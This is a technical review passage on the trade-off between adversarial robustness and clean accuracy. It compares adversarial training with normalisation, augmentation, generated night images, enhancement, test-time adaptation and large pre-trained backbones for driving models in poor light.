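Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain the loss with an artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1, which could stand for a right or left bend. One strong feature, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each with a very slight tendency towards the label:

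$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1) \qquad \eta = \frac{3}{\sqrt d}$$

With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and each feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

An adversary that can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each weak feature against the label. The average of the weak features then has mean −0.03y, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

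| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Uses only the strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Standard training finds the first classifier, and adversarial training finds the second. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ on this task has robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so robust accuracy must fall towards zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the task.

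In driving, the strong feature might be a painted lane line, and the weak features might be thousands of small differences in road texture. A model that has learned to ignore the texture can't use it to find the lane where the paint has worn away.

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when there are few training images. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly with handwritten digits, where the altered images acted as extra training data. The benefit shrank as they added real images, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

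### A setting for the trade-off

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a method called TRADES that lets a team choose how much clean accuracy to give up. They divide the errors under attack into two groups: images that the model already gets wrong, and images that it gets right but that a permitted change would turn into errors. The training objective has a term for each:

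$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term compares the output with the label, as in standard training. The second, weighted by 1/λ, compares the outputs on the original and altered images.

Suppose one steering model is wrong by 0.1 degrees on a clean image, and an adversary can move its output by 1 degree. A second model is wrong by 0.5 degrees, but the adversary can move its output by only 0.3 degrees. If we square both quantities and weight the adversary's effect by 1/λ, the models' losses are 0.01 + 1/λ and 0.25 + 0.09/λ. The first model has the lower loss when 1/λ is 0.1 (0.11 against 0.26), but the second does when 1/λ is 1 (0.34 against 1.01).

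Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of 8:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As 1/λ rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0.

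The second term doesn't use the label, so a team could apply it to unlabelled night drives. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also fills in missing labels with a standard model's predictions. That is riskier at night, because a standard model that misreads dark scenes would produce wrong labels.

### How many parameters a smooth model needs

The trade-off could also arise because networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes far more parameters than just fitting it. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of distance between images. For n training images with d numbers each, and a model with p parameters, the law says roughly that

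$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model can fit n training examples with about n parameters, but its Lipschitz constant is then at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters, and halving the constant takes four times as many.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same value on most images, so the chance that it fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

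Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to ImageNet, in what they call a highly speculative estimate. ImageNet has 14 million images of about 200,000 numbers each, but real photographs vary in far fewer ways than that. They assume the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller, which means a robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size some of those networks had already reached.

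The same uncertainty makes it hard to say whether a driving model is large enough. Suppose a team has 100,000 different colour frames of 160 by 48 pixels, each made up of 23,040 numbers. Under the law, the model needs 2.3 billion parameters if all 23,040 dimensions count, but only 4 million if the effective dimension is 40.

The law applies only to models that fit the training data so closely that they also fit noise in the labels. In driving data, this noise includes slight differences in how two people steer through the same bend, so the limit may not apply to a model that doesn't copy each driver's small corrections. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could have this effect.

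They also assume that the images follow a distribution on which smooth functions rarely stray far from their average. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the same limit under a weaker version of this assumption but adds a condition on the model. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have extended the law to common classification losses. But *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without the assumption, about n parameters may be enough.

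### The objection that the trade-off isn't inherent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy, because images of different classes differ by more than an adversary is usually allowed to change them. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some pixel. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can close only 16 levels of that gap, even by altering both images.

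They prove that when classes are separated like this, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. This classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible image of each class and assigns the image to the closest class. No change smaller than half the gap can alter the classification.

Building this classifier would require knowing every image each class can contain, so the proof doesn't provide a training method. Yang and colleagues found that networks trained for robustness did much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for some methods and raised both clean and robust accuracy. This suggests that better training can recover some of the lost accuracy.

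The proof is consistent with the result from Tsipras and colleagues because the classes in their artificial task overlap. Predicting a steering angle differs from both cases because it involves no classes. Two nearly identical frames may need angles of 3.0 and 3.1 degrees, so some error under attack is unavoidable, but it can be small.

### Which arguments apply to changes of light

The example with weak features depends on an adversary that can shift 10,000 features independently, which a change of light can't do. Suppose half of the weak features rise with the label and the other half fall. A standard classifier adds the first half and subtracts the second, so brightening all of them by 0.06 cancels out and leaves its accuracy at 99.87%. A model can therefore resist uniform brightening without giving up its weak features.

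If darkness instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every feature, accuracy falls to 98.3% for the classifier that averages the weak features and to 80.7% for the adversarially trained one, which uses only the strong feature. Adversarial training helped with noise on CIFAR-10, so this example is a poor guide to night driving, but it shows that a feature can be robust to an adversary and still be vulnerable to noise.

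The separation argument doesn't apply directly to lighting changes either. Scaling the brightness by 0.4 changes a pixel value of 200 by 120 levels, more than the gap between the closest CIFAR-10 classes. The relevant test is whether two scenes that need different outputs can end up looking the same. They can if the adversary is allowed to make the image almost black, overexpose the sky or turn a red traffic light green. With narrower limits, this should be rare.

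The law of robustness concerns smoothness in every direction an image can change. A lighting adversary uses only a few of those directions, so the law doesn't imply that lighting-based training needs an enormous model. The TRADES objective does apply to lighting changes, with the altered image T_p(x) in place of x + δ.

None of these arguments gives a strong reason to expect lighting-based training with sensible limits to lower clean accuracy. Most of the evidence below is about pixel-level training, where there are stronger reasons to expect a drop.

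### A robot that misread gestures

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested how much accuracy adversarial training loses on a wheeled robot that follows a person. A neural network uses the robot's camera to recognise gestures that switch the robot on or off. They fine-tuned the last few layers of a ResNet-50 on 1,825 images, using FGSM with pixel budgets of 0, 1 and 2. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 98.4% with a budget of 0, 92.8% with 1 and 71.9% with 2.

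They then counted misread gestures in seven scenarios with the real robot. The networks trained with budgets of 0 and 1 each misread two gestures, and the one trained with a budget of 2 misread 18. A 5.6-point loss in clean accuracy therefore made no measurable difference to the robot's performance, while a larger loss made it much worse. In the three scenarios with direct sunlight or artificial light, the first two networks made no mistakes and the third made five. These numbers are small, but they come from real light and show no sign that adversarial training helped.

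A second network steered the robot using laser range measurements. Lechner and colleagues trained it with certified bounds so that it would never drive forward into a nearby object. The standard network completed all seven scenarios, although an attack could make it drive into an obstacle. Three networks with increasingly strict guarantees completed five, four and none of them.

### The 2022 follow-up

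In 2022, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer techniques had solved the problem. They trained 456 models for three tasks: driving, recognising gestures and steering the robot by laser. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and adversarial weight perturbation, which alters the network's parameters as well as its input.

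The driving networks predicted road curvature from a single camera image. The baseline was a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters. A larger convolutional network had 7.7 million, and a vision transformer had 2.0 million. Training used a multi-step version of FGSM, with pixel budgets from 0 to 8 for each type of network.

Each combination of model and budget was trained on summer and winter drives, then tested in 400 runs in the VISTA simulator, 200 in summer and winter and 200 in autumn and at night. The summer and winter test recordings were separate from the training data.

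Most of the networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. After adversarial training with large budgets, no network could drive safely in these familiar seasons. The larger convolutional network and the transformer performed best with large budgets, which is consistent with the law of robustness. Stronger weight decay helped only with small budgets, and the smoother activation function made driving worse.

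Adversarial training also made every type of network worse in the unfamiliar conditions, most clearly in autumn. Networks with standard training drove best across all four conditions. These results are the most direct evidence on whether pixel-level training prepares a driving model for different light, and they suggest it does not.

The evidence from Lechner and colleagues has several limits. The largest drop came in autumn, which changes the colour of the trees and the ground as well as the light, so the result for night is less clear. The networks were small, and the driving tests didn't include the large pre-trained features that did well in Mallak and Maalouf's tests. Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture and laser networks five times each from different random starts, but they don't report doing this for the driving networks. Some of the smaller differences between driving networks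 could therefore be due to chance.

They also rescaled every image to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes uniform changes in brightness and contrast before the image reaches the network. This gave the standard networks some protection against simple dimming, so adversarial training had less to improve than it would in a model without this step.

The laser task gave a similar result to driving. The largest network reached 85.2% accuracy with standard training and 78.7% with the mildest safety guarantee. No network with a guarantee reached the 80% that Lechner and colleagues considered necessary for the real robot. Making the networks up to 16 times larger usually raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

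### A large transformer that lost no accuracy

The gesture task provides the best evidence for adversarial training. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned whole pre-trained networks this time, instead of only the last layers, and tested them on 459 new images. The table shows the networks' clean accuracy.

| Training | ResNet-50 (24 million parameters) | ViT-Small (22 million) | ViT-Large (304 million) |
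|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| Budget 1 | 86.1% | 84.6% | 89.9% |
| Budget 2 | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Budget 4 | 68.6% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Budget 8 | 51.8% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| Budget 4, with weight perturbation | 67.7% | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| Budget 8, with weight perturbation | 41.4% | 66.6% | 88.9% |

ViT-Large, the largest transformer, lost no clean accuracy with budgets of 1 or 2, or with a budget of 8 and weight perturbation. In the last case, its robust accuracy rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. Its clean accuracy appears to have improved by 3 to 4 points, but these differences are small given that results varied by about 3 points across five training runs.

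ViT-Small with standard training was still the most accurate network. Only it and the standard ResNet-50 exceeded 90%, roughly the accuracy that seemed necessary in the earlier robot tests. The standard ViT-Large was a weak baseline, perhaps because it overfitted the roughly 1,800 training images. Adversarial training may have helped it in the same way it helped digit classifiers trained on few images.

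Some of the lowest scores probably reflect failed training rather than a trade-off. A network that always outputs "idle" would get 41.4% of the test images right, and several of the networks trained with a budget of 8 scored almost exactly that. Lowering the learning rate or increasing the budget gradually might have prevented this.

In Lechner and colleagues' gesture results, ResNet-50 with a budget of 4 lost 25 points of clean accuracy and gained 75 points of robust accuracy. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that the loss in accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Their results better support another version of the conclusion they give, that the loss in accuracy is much larger than the improvement from the newer techniques. For a team that cares about poor light rather than attacks, the gain in robust accuracy has little value unless driving at dusk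 improves too.

### Separate normalisation for clean and adversarial images

AdvProp, which did fairly well in fog in the tests by Kireev and colleagues, uses adversarial images in training to try to raise accuracy on clean ones. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which introduced it, attributes much of the usual loss of clean accuracy to batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale each signal inside a convolutional network using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of images, and these statistics differ between adversarial and clean images.

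Suppose a signal has a mean of 2 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. In an equal mix, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.41. A typical clean value of 2 then becomes −0.71 after normalisation, instead of the 0 it would be in a network trained only on clean images. AdvProp avoids this by using separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, while both still train the same filters.

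On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, by 0.7 percentage points. It also raised accuracy by 6.5 points on simulated corruptions and by 7.0 points on the difficult natural photographs of ImageNet-A. Larger networks gained more. The corruption figure is an average, so it could include a loss on reduced contrast like the one on CIFAR-10.

Det-AdvProp, from *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021), adapts the method to object detectors. A detector has one loss for naming objects and another for locating them. Det-AdvProp makes an adversarial image from each loss and trains on the more damaging one. This raised the average precision of EfficientDet detectors by 1.1 points on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. The gain was 3.8 points on simulated distortions and 1.3 points on a different image collection.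 The gain on clean images is encouraging for a driving team, but none of these tests compares day with night.

Using separate statistics can also cause problems at night. The clean layers learn their statistics mostly from daytime images, and the adversarial layers learn theirs from slightly altered versions of the same images, so both sets may be poorly suited to a dark road. A team could compare both sets on its dusk images before discarding the adversarial one.

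Vision transformers usually normalise each image separately, so they don't have the mixing problem. Lechner and colleagues mention a method that raised the clean accuracy of vision transformers by training them on mild attacks with a hierarchical structure. Adversarial training can therefore improve clean accuracy without separate batch statistics.

### Choosing the budget and the share of adversarial images

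The budget usually has the largest effect on how much ordinary driving gets worse. In the first gesture study, raising it from 1 to 2 levels made a usable robot unreliable, and Kireev and colleagues got better results on simulated corruptions with a budget of 1 than with 8. A team can start with standard training and raise the budget in small steps, stopping when ordinary driving gets worse by more than the team will accept. It should set that limit before it sees the results for poor light.

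Keeping some clean images in every batch also reduces the drop in clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare training entirely on adversarial images with training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial ones. Standard training on the same images gave 92.2% clean accuracy.

| Pixel budget | Clean accuracy: half adversarial | Clean accuracy: all adversarial | Robust accuracy: half adversarial | Robust accuracy: all adversarial |
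|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 86.5% | 55.6% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 79.6% | 37.6% | 41.9% |

With a budget of 8, the mix recovers 5.1 points of clean accuracy but loses 4.4 points of robust accuracy. That loss should matter little to a team that wants better driving at dusk and isn't worried about attacks.

A study of dangerous traffic suggests that the best share of adversarial scenes in training may be well below 100% for driving too. In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) inserted a vehicle on a collision course into reconstructed nuScenes scenes, then fine-tuned three driving models on different mixtures of the original and altered scenes. The adversary was another vehicle, so the results are not evidence about light.

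The models drove closed-loop in ten of the original scenes, without the added vehicle, so this tests fairly ordinary driving. The score combines progress along the route with safety and comfort, and higher is better.

| Share of adversarial data | UniAD | VAD | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
| 75% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
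| 100% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

All three models drove best with 25% or 50% adversarial data. At 75%, UniAD's score was well below its score with no adversarial data, partly because its comfort score had halved. The harm from too much adversarial data appeared only when the models drove. An open-loop test would have led to a choice of 100%, because at that share the models had the fewest planned collisions in the altered scenes and fewer in the original scenes than with no adversarial data.

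The exact percentages are uncertain because Xie and colleagues trained each model only once per mixture and tested it on only ten scenes. UniAD's score falls sharply at 75% and partly recovers at 100%, which looks more like chance than a real pattern. The labels also overstate the share of dangerous scenes. Only 549 of the 700 training scenes had an adversarial version, and the original scenes were used for the rest, so "100%" means about 78%. A team working on light could copy this test, replacing the added vehicle with altered lighting.

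### Larger models and weight perturbation

A larger network can improve both clean and robust accuracy. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, replacing a ResNet-18 with a much larger network while keeping 1/λ at 1 raised clean accuracy from 87.0% to 88.6% and robust accuracy from 44.7% to 49.1%. But size alone didn't help the convolutional networks in the gesture task. With a budget of 4, ResNet-50 scored 68.6% on clean images, ResNet-101 41.5% and ResNet-152 50.8%.

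Researchers have also applied adversarial training at a much larger scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a set of over a billion web images. The model beat the previous record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 percentage points under a limit on how much attacks could change pixels. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Robustness Studies* (2024) reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90% with further scaling, partly because some attacked images no longer match their original labels, even to people. Both studies tested classifiers against attacks, so they show that adversarial training can scale, but not that it would help a car at dusk.

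Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second adversary, which makes a small change v to the network's parameters:

$$\min_\theta \ \max_{v \in V} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

V limits the size of v. The training favours parameters that still work after a small change, which tends to make the network perform better on new images. In the gesture task, it raised ViT-Large's clean accuracy from 47.2% to 88.9% with a budget of 8, but lowered ResNet-50's from 51.8% to 41.4%. A team should therefore test the method on its own network before relying on it.

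### Fine-tuning on clean images

A team can also recover some accuracy on clean images by fine-tuning on them alone at the end of training, as Shen and colleagues did. The model may gradually lose what it learned from the altered images, so the team needs to check its accuracy in other light too. The team can save a copy at regular intervals, test each copy on ordinary daytime drives and real dusk images, and stop when the dusk score begins to fall.

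## Other defences and how they compare

Simpler methods can also make a driving model less sensitive to light. A fair comparison with adversarial training gives every method the same amount of computation. Adversarial training with seven search steps takes about eight times the computation of standard training, so the standard model should also get about eight times its usual amount, through longer training, more altered images or a larger network. Each method should also get the same number of attempts at choosing its settings, because a method tuned twenty times will usually beat one tuned once.

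The alternatives are listed roughly from least to most demanding of resources: first those that add computation almost entirely during training, then those that slow the processing of every frame in the car, and finally extra sensors.

### Normalising each image

Per-image normalisation subtracts an image's mean m from every pixel and divides by its standard deviation s, so a pixel x becomes z = (x − m)/s. If a change of light turns every pixel into x′ = ax + b, with a above zero, the mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes as. The normalised pixel is then

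$$z' = \frac{(ax+b)-(am+b)}{as} = \frac{x-m}{s} = z$$

Normalising each image by its own mean and standard deviation exactly cancels a uniform scaling of brightness. For example, a strip of lane paint and road with values 200, 100, 200 and 100 normalises to 1, −1, 1 and −1. Dimming the strip by a factor of 0.4 changes its values to 80, 40, 80 and 40, which normalise to the same four numbers. Many networks instead subtract a fixed mean computed once over the training set, which does not cancel the change in brightness.

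An adversary that controls only a and b can't affect a model with per-image normalisation, except through clipping. If the model normalises each colour channel separately, the same is true of AdvStyle, which changes only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. A team should therefore add normalisation first and use adversarial training for the changes that normalisation doesn't remove.

Dividing the pixel values by s cannot undo clipping, because no later step can recover the difference between two pixels that have both reached 255. It also doesn't reduce noise relative to the signal, because it scales both together.

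Local light is the biggest problem. If a shadow dims only the second half of the strip, the values become 200, 100, 80 and 40, which normalise to 1.61, −0.08, −0.42 and −1.10. The shaded paint is still darker than the sunlit road. Headlights can also reduce the contrast between paint and asphalt after normalisation. If an image of a dark road has a standard deviation of 5 levels, paint that is 9 levels brighter than the asphalt differs from it by 1.8 standard deviations. If headlights then fill 1% of the image with pixels of 255 and the rest averages 20, the standard deviation rises to about 24, and the difference falls to about 0.4 standard deviations.

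### AugMix and AutoAugment

Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of its images without searching for the worst one. AugMix (2019) passes an image through three chains of random operations, such as rotation or reducing the number of brightness levels, and averages the results with the original:

$$x_{mix} = u\,x + (1-u)\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\,C_k(x)$$

C_k is a chain, and the weights u and w_k are random, with the three w_k adding up to 1. The training also penalises differences between the model's outputs for the original image and for two mixed copies, so it processes three images instead of one and needs roughly three times the usual computation.

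Mixing makes the changes mild. If the chains turn a pixel of 100 into 40, 130 and 100, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 79. With u = 0.5, that average is mixed equally with the original pixel, giving about 90, even though one chain darkened the pixel to 40. The standard version of AugMix leaves out simple changes of brightness, contrast and colour because its designers wanted to test on them. A team working on light should put them back. In Shen and colleagues' steering tests, AugMix lowered clean accuracy and helped only a little with unseen corruptions.

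AutoAugment (2018) includes changes to brightness, contrast and colour. It tries many combinations of operations, trains a small network with each, and keeps the combinations that give the best validation accuracy. This search can take thousands of GPU-hours, but a team can reuse a published result with almost no extra computation.

AutoAugment's search may not matter much for night driving. In Zheng and colleagues' test on real night images, RandAugment, which chooses operations at random, did almost as well. AutoAugment's search also optimises for the images in the validation set, so if those are all daytime images, it does not specifically select for operations that help after dark.

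### RoCA

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, train a planner to agree with a second predictor that works by comparing scenes. This predictor stores 7,168 learned scene descriptions, each paired with a path from recorded driving, in groups of similar paths. For a new scene with features e, it picks a group and predicts the path

$$\hat p = \bar w + \kappa(e,B)\,\kappa(B,B)^{-1}\,(W-\bar w)$$

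B holds the group's scene descriptions, W holds their paths, and w̄ is the average path. The function κ measures similarity, so the stored scenes most like the new one have the most influence. This is a Gaussian process, which also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The planner's training gives more uncertain predictions less weight.

The main low-light test used SparseDrive, a planner that Yasarla and colleagues ran open-loop on artificially darkened nuScenes images:

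| Training | Trained on darkened images? | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 0.577 m | 0.145% |
| RoCA regularisation | No | 0.564 m | 0.129% |
| Standard, then fine-tuned on recorded paths | Yes | 0.547 m | 0.228% |
| RoCA, adapted without recorded paths | Yes | 0.531 m | 0.098% |
| RoCA, adapted with recorded paths | Yes | 0.526 m | 0.090% |

The regularisation alone made little difference. The collision rate fell from 0.145% to 0.129%, a difference of roughly one sample in a validation set of about 6,000. Adaptation helped more, but it involved training on darkened images, so it prepares the planner for a known condition rather than an unfamiliar one.

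There was also little for a defence to fix, because SparseDrive planned no better on the original images than on the darkened ones. On the originals it had an error of 0.65 metres and a collision rate of 0.14%. One likely reason darkening did so little harm is that SparseDrive receives the car's own motion as an input and can predict much of the path without the camera.

Motion blur was a harder test, and it is relevant here because cameras use longer exposures at night. It raised the collision rate to 0.369%, and the regularisation reduced this to 0.208% without any blurred training images.

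RoCA's extra training took about 13 hours on two A100 graphics processors, on top of 24 hours for the base model. A comparison at equal compute would give the standard planner another 13 hours. The regularised planner runs at its usual speed, but SparseDrive's time per frame rises from 133 to 167 milliseconds if the Gaussian process is also used to predict paths in the car.

### Generated night images

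A generator can turn labelled daytime photographs into night images, which then serve as ordinary training data. Early image-translation networks, such as MUNIT, learn from separate collections of day and night photographs. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produce more realistic pictures but sometimes add objects that weren't in the original. World models, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos (2025), generate video sequences, which suits planners that use several frames. Every car and lane line must stay consistent from frame to frame, or the labels will be wrong.

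Shapiro and colleagues combined several of these tools. They replayed the same simulated drive in clear weather and in fog, rain and darkness, which gave them perfectly matched pairs of images. A diffusion model made the pictures more realistic, and they blended its output I_D with the simulator's image I_S:

$$I_B = w\,I_D + (1-w)\,I_S$$

The weight w varies across the picture and is low where the diffusion model tends to make mistakes, such as on cyclists. A translation network then learned from the matched pairs and converted real daytime photographs.

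They added the converted images to the training data of a segmentation network with a large pre-trained backbone, the part of a network that extracts features. The scores are for ACDC's validation images:

| Training images | Night | Clear | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 57.8% | 78.6% | 75.1% |
| Plus simple augmentation | 60.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Plus simple augmentation and generated images | 60.5% | 81.7% | 76.5% |
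| Clear and real adverse images | 62.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% |

The generated images did not improve results at night. Simple changes to gamma, colour and blur raised the score by 2.8 points, compared with 4.3 for real adverse images, and the elaborate pipeline raised the overall score mainly by improving results on clear images. In object detection, the best version of the pipeline left out the diffusion model. A team should therefore try simple augmentation before building a generator, and keep a generator only if it improves the score on real night images.

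### Enhancing the image before the model

Low-light enhancement brightens the image before the driving model receives it. Many methods follow the Retinex model, which treats each pixel as the product of the surface's reflectance R and the light L falling on it:

$$x = R\,L \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat R = x/\hat L$$

A network estimates the illumination L̂, usually as a smooth map, and divides the image by it. This can correct a shadow, which normalisation can't. If L̂ is 1 in sunlight and 0.4 in the shade, the shaded strip's pixel values of 80 and 40 return to 200 and 100. But where L̂ is 0.05, the division multiplies the noise by 20 along with the signal.

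Brightening a dark image doesn't necessarily make it easier for a network to use. *IAF-Net* (2026), a study of road segmentation in low light, notes that earlier enhancers mainly aimed for good image quality, and that better-looking images don't always make segmentation more stable. An enhancer that smooths away noise can also erase a faint pedestrian. Training the enhancer on the driving model's loss should reduce this risk.

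Methods for removing fog may not carry over to darkness. *LiDSeg* (2026) uses features from a haze-removal network to guide a fast segmentation network. Even after training on ACDC's labelled adverse-condition images, it scored only 54.9–56.0% at night, its weakest condition. According to the paper, this is because fog, rain and snow affect an image's channels in similar ways, so one set of adjustments suits all three but not night.

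*DarkDriving* (2026) provides real day and night images of the same scenes, along with tests of whether enhancement improves 2D and 3D object detection. A team can use it to check whether its own enhancer helps detection.

Enhancement also delays every decision. If the enhancer takes 20 milliseconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another 0.6 metres before it responds. At 30 frames per second, those 20 milliseconds take up more than half the time available for each frame. A team should compare the enhancer and model together with a larger model that takes the same total time.

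### Adapting during the drive

Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the model while the car drives, without labels. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* describes P²-TTA, which adjusts only the scales and offsets in some of the normalisation layers, about 0.01% of the parameters. It does so by reducing the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_i) + \lambda\,\|\hat p - p\|^2$$

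The first term averages the entropy H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) over the model's N perception outputs, where q is the probability the model gives an object. Entropy is highest when q is 50%. The second term compares the car's actual position p with the position p̂ that the model predicted from the previous frame. P²-TTA keeps an update only if it reduces the second term.

Minimising entropy makes the model more confident whether or not it is right. Entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 when a pedestrian's probability rises from 60% to 90%, and also when it drops from 40% to 10%. If the detector gives a dimly lit pedestrian a probability of 40%, reducing entropy can make it miss the pedestrian. The position term doesn't reliably prevent this, because the car may have followed the right path up to that moment.

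On nuScenes images with the strongest brightness corruption, P²-TTA removed an average of 24.7% of the planning error that the corruption added across six models. The absolute gain was sometimes tiny, as with UniAD, whose error fell from 0.98 to 0.97 metres, compared with 0.94 on clean images. The error of ST-P3, an older planner, fell from 4.06 to 3.76 metres, compared with 3.28 on clean images. As in the other benchmarks, this corruption makes images lighter, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works in darkness.

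The adaptation took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor, and 47.2 milliseconds for UniAD. It also needs several frames to take effect, which is a weakness at the mouth of a tunnel, where the light changes within about a second.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, gives results on ACDC's real night images. A SegFormer network trained on clear images scored 40.3% at night without adaptation. Replacing its batch normalisation statistics lowered the score to 38.2%, and TENT, which minimises entropy, lowered it to 37.5%. According to the survey, the scores dropped because both methods adjust batch normalisation, while SegFormer mostly uses layer normalisation. The best method in the comparison, SVDP, reached 44.2%.

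A model that adapts while driving is also harder to approve for the road, because it is no longer exactly the model that passed the tests.

### Large pre-trained backbones

Large pre-trained networks did best in Mallak and Maalouf's closed-loop tests, and they also lead on ACDC. *Rein++* (2025) describes Rein-G, a method that keeps the large network fixed and trains small added modules that adjust the features between its layers. With DINOv2-Large, this trains 3 million parameters instead of 304 million and takes 9.3 hours on one A100.

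The table compares overall scores on ACDC's test images. All these methods learned to segment from labelled images taken in clear conditions.

| Method | Images of poor conditions used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptSegNet | Real, unlabelled | 33.4% |
| MIC | Real, unlabelled | 70.4% |
| ICM | Real, unlabelled | 75.7% |
| Rein-G | None | 77.6% |
| Shapiro and colleagues | Generated, with colours matched to a few real images | 78.6% |
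| SoMA | Sources differ | 78.8% |

*ICM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these results, 75.7%. The method takes patches that the network labels confidently, pastes them over uncertain patches of the same class in the same image, and trains the network to give the same answer for both versions of the image. Its score is the highest among the methods compared in the paper, all of which adapt to unlabelled images, but Rein-G scores higher without using any. Li and colleagues suspect that ICM helps less in severe darkness, where the network confuses sky with vegetation.

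*SoMA* (2024) has the highest score, 78.8%. It adjusts only the less important components of a pre-trained network's weights. Shapiro and colleagues report the score and list SoMA among the methods that train on unlabelled images of the new conditions, although its own paper presents it as a method for unseen conditions.

Night is still the hardest condition. Rein-G scored 70.6% at night, against 76.4% in fog, 78.2% in rain and 79.5% in snow. HGFormer, an earlier method in the same comparison, scored 52.7% at night. These scores are on the test images, so they aren't comparable with scores on the validation images, such as the 57.8% above.

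Rein-G typically fails on simulated noise. On street scenes with the strongest corruptions, it scored 81.5% with brightness changes and 78.9% with reduced contrast, but only 13.1% with shot noise and 6.2% with Gaussian noise. HGFormer did much better on the two types of noise, at 32.9% and 27.2%, but far worse than Rein-G on real night images. Performance on heavy simulated noise therefore poorly predicted which method would work at night. Combining Rein-G with pixel-level adversarial training may still be worth trying, because in tests on small images that training helped most against noise.

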